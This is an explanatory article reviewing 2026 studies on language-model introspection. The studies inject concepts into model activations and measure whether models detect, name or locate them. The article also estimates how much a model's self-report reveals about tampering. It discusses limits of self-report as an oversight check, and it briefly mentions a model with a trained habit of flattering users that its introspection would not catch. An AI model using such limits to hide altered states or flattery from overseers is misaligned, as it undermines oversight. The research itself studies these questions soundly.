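Gemma was much less reliable about where a concept had come from. When the researchers showed it a blank grey image and injected a concept at the strength that worked best, it reported seeing the concept in the image in 23% of trials. At twice that strength, the figure was 51%. When they injected a pattern for pizza at the points where the network processes the image, it described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

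Adding a real object to the image also reduced the share of injected thoughts that Gemma detected from 45% to 15%. The share it detected, named correctly and did not mistake for something visible fell from 35% to 3%. A self-model can thus retain the content of a state without retaining its source. For someone who relies on the model to describe photographs, mistaking an injected concept for something in the image is worse than missing the concept altogether.

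### Why some changes go unnoticed

How often a model detects an injection depends heavily on the concept. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, injected 500 concepts into Gemma and split them into two groups by detection rate. Gemma detected the 242 easier concepts about 66% of the time on average and the other 258 about 9% of the time. It detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none.

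Asking again does little to help a model identify concepts it consistently misses. In the experiments with images, Gemma identified the injected concept on 32% of attempts when its replies varied at random. Over five attempts, it identified 70 of the 150 concepts at least once. It would have identified about 128 if every concept had the same 32% chance each time.

Macar and colleagues traced part of the process inside the network. Components they call gates push the model towards answering "no" by default. Many other components in earlier layers each respond weakly to particular kinds of change, and together they can switch the gates off. When the researchers returned the most important gates to their normal activity after an injection, the share of trials on which Gemma reported the injection fell from about 40% to 10%. The model still had information about the injected concept, because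 it could often name the concept if the researchers supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought".

The ability to detect an injected thought comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this training, Gemma claimed about 40% of the time that it detected a thought, whether or not one had been injected. In another model, the ability appeared during the stage of training that compares a preferred reply with a rejected one.

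But training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activations that makes Gemma refuse requests, the share of injections it detected at one injection strength rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. They also trained a single constant adjustment to the network, which raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. Much of the missing information was already in the network, as with Plunkett and colleagues' models, which described their preferences better after practice in reporting.

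*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers injected a concept during the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model had to rely on what it had stored from the earlier text. When they asked a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. Yet layers near the end of the network carried a clear signal of the injection, though it faded in the last two or three.

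The signal affected the model's answer when the researchers began by giving the model a document on how a network could access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" was then 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The same document lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A model's "no" may therefore depend more on how the question is asked than on what the network contains.

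Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also measured how much information about the concept's identity survived. They injected one of nine concepts and gave the model a numbered list to choose from. With the most favourable of 24 versions of the prompt, the answers forming in a late layer carried 1.66 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the concept. These answers were almost always correct for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this method can't tell whether the model recognised the concept or the injection just made the concept's name more likely, as injections ordinarily do.

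### Finding where the change is

A model can also report the location of a change. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a text with ten labelled positions. They injected a concept at one position or nowhere, and the model had to answer with the position's label or "none". They scored only the start of the answer, so the model couldn't pick up clues from its own reply.

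| Model | Named the right position after an injection | Answered "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing would pick the right position 10% of the time. When Zou and colleagues changed the activations by the same amount in a random direction, accuracy fell below 10%, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the change. But the results overstate how well the models locate concepts in general, because the researchers tested only concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials. The models also named a position on 11% to 37% of trials without an injection, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama named a position on 87% of these trials.

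Zou and colleagues traced these answers to two groups of attention heads, the components that bring information from one part of a text to another. "Gate" heads affect whether the model reports any position, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer help choose which one. In one experiment, the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model usually named the position from the router heads' run. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the model named a position less often and could answer "none" even when the router heads still carried the right location.

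These gate heads may not be part of the mechanism Macar and colleagues found. In their experiments, no single attention head made much difference, and the gates were in a different kind of component. The tasks and models also differed.

### A push towards "yes"

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that this explains the whole effect in Llama 3.1 8B. Injections moved the model towards "yes" just as much when the question was whether the moon is made of green cheese. The paper notes that larger models may not have this problem. Macar and colleagues cite a similar finding by Victor Godet in Mistral-22B, with questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. But Godet later found that the model could detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers.

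Lindsey ran this control on Opus 4.1, and injections did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions. He also considered whether the model claimed to detect a thought just to talk about the concept. When he invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still passed on 18% of trials. In Gemma, injections never changed a correct "no" to "yes" on 100 factual questions.

Obvious factual questions may be too easy a control, however. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues included questions people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injections raised the probability of a wrong "yes" to these by up to 26 percentage points. For some prompts, this increase was larger than the effect on the question about injection.

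Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen questions similar to the original one. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Even at a layer where it reported injections into itself clearly more often, on 29% of trials it claimed to feel that it had hands, and on 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it reported injections into itself more often than it gave any of these other answers, so a push towards "yes" accounts for some of those reports but not all.

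A general push can't explain how the models in Zou and colleagues' task picked the correct position out of ten. It also doesn't fit another result from Macar and colleagues. For pairs of concepts that Gemma noticed easily, they injected the difference between the two patterns, first in one direction and then in the other. Both directions produced a report in 23% of pairs, which shouldn't happen if noticing depended on a push in one direction.

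### Noticing that something is wrong

A different objection accepts that models detect injections but questions whether this is introspection. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a model might represent its own state as unusual, or might just be sensitive to irregularity and report it. A person who stumbles over a misprint reacts to something irregular without thinking about her own mind. Similarly, an injection of "bread" could make an ordinary text seem odd to a model because the text has nothing to do with bread, and the model might then attribute the oddness to an injection. Qwen's frequent reports of injections into another model fit this explanation, at least at some layers.

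Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. They argue that a report meets Lindsey's criteria if the anomaly is in the model's own activations and the report depends on it internally and doesn't just translate it into words. Macar and colleagues also cite Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, who worry that an intervention may separately cause a state and a matching report. They consider noticing an injection the best available protection against this, because the pattern for bread has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection.

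The reply seems right about grounding, but it leaves the fourth criterion open because no one has yet shown that the model represents its state as its own. A grounded report that something is unusual is enough for detecting tampering, but learning about the model's goals requires the model to represent far more than that.

### What a model can put into words

Detecting a change and naming it depend on different parts of a network. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied naming in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the word's chance of appearing then or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This gave one pattern per word at each layer. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global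 workspace in language models* (2026), only a few dozen of these patterns are active at a time, and they make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, the pattern for "soccer" was strong just before the model answered "soccer". When they replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". They also used Lindsey's method to extract patterns for whole concepts, and split each into a part made up of word patterns and a remainder. The word-pattern part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance, but swapping it alone moved the new answer into the model's top five on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

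So most of what researchers inject with a concept is in a form that the model can hardly report. Variance measures the size of a pattern, not what it conveys, so this doesn't mean that 93% of the information is lost. The method also identifies patterns that affect words, which made some connection with verbal reports inevitable. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

A model can also use one representation while it reports another. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. However, when it continued the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Its report was grounded in the pattern the researchers had changed, but that pattern did not determine the language it wrote in.

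Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the test with injected thoughts, but they began the model's answer with a claim to have detected one and let the model finish it. Without an injection, its most likely completion was "elephant". When they injected the pattern for a word, the model usually named that word. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports the same kind of test on two models with a different design, called Mamba. One ranked the injected word first in 49 of 101 cases and the other in 93 of 99. Because the researchers supplied the "yes", these results show that models can name an injected concept, but not whether they would have noticed it. The Mamba paper makes this point about its own results.

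### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose a company suspects that someone has altered a model's activations in 5% of its conversations, and asks the model about each conversation. The model reports 20% of the changes and gives a false alarm in 1% of unaltered conversations. In 10,000 conversations, it answers "yes" in 100 of the 500 altered ones and 95 of the 9,500 unaltered ones. A "yes" therefore raises the probability of a change from 5% to 100/195, or about 51%.

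The model answers "no" in the other 9,805 conversations, of which 400 involve a change. A "no" lowers the probability of a change only to about 4%, so the company can't use it to rule one out. If checking a conversation takes little effort, the company should check those with a "yes", because it will find a change in about half of them. On average, an answer removes about 9% of the uncertainty, measured in bits, over whether a conversation involves a change.

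The table repeats the calculation with rates from three of the experiments, again assuming that 5% of conversations involve a change.

| Model and conditions | "Yes" after a change | "Yes" without a change | Chance of a change after "yes" | Chance of a change after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed example | 20% | 1% | 51% | 4.1% |
| Gemma with its refusal pattern removed | 64% | 7.3% | 32% | 2.0% |
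| Qwen 32B with the explanatory document | 40% | 0.8% | 72% | 3.1% |
| Gemma with images | 45% | 0.31% | 88% | 2.8% |

Without its refusal pattern, Gemma detects the most changes, but its "yes" is the least reliable. Unaltered conversations are so much more common than altered ones that even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. The researchers told their models that about half the trials would contain an injection, and in Macar and colleagues' experiments half of the trials did. At that rate, a "yes" from the model in the constructed example would be right 95% of the time.

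The calculation is also valid only if the error rates stay the same outside the experiment. In the experiments with images, Gemma gave a false alarm on only 3 of 972 trials. But with a reworded prompt, it reported an injected thought on 93% of pictures of objects when nothing had been injected, giving associations such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. With that prompt, the company could learn almost nothing from a "yes".

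Asking ten times would help only if the model's misses were random. If the model had an independent 20% chance of detecting a change each time, it would detect 89% of changes within ten questions, but it would also give at least one false alarm in about 10% of unaltered conversations. If it always detected the same fifth of concepts and never the rest, asking ten times would reveal no more changes than asking once. Gemma is somewhere between these extremes.

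### From injected states to ordinary ones

Researchers all acknowledge that injection is artificial. It produces activations the model never encountered in training, and researchers choose the layer and strength at which reports work best. They also usually tell the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies showed any sign that the model had recognised the injected concept.

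The states that people most want to ask about, such as preferences, plans and reasons for decisions, are also more complicated than a single word. An experimenter who injects "bread" knows the correct answer. A preference may involve many patterns at once, and no one has a list of them to check the report against. Lindsey suggests injecting whole propositions or preferences as a next step. The abilities he tested seem to depend on separate mechanisms, so success with one kind of state is weak evidence about another.

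The most serious difficulty is that noticing an injection may depend on a contrast with what is normal in the context, which an ordinary state lacks. If training has given a model a habit of flattering its users, the activations behind the flattery are normal input for the rest of the network. A mechanism that responds to unusual activations would not detect them, and the model could truthfully report that it had noticed nothing unusual.
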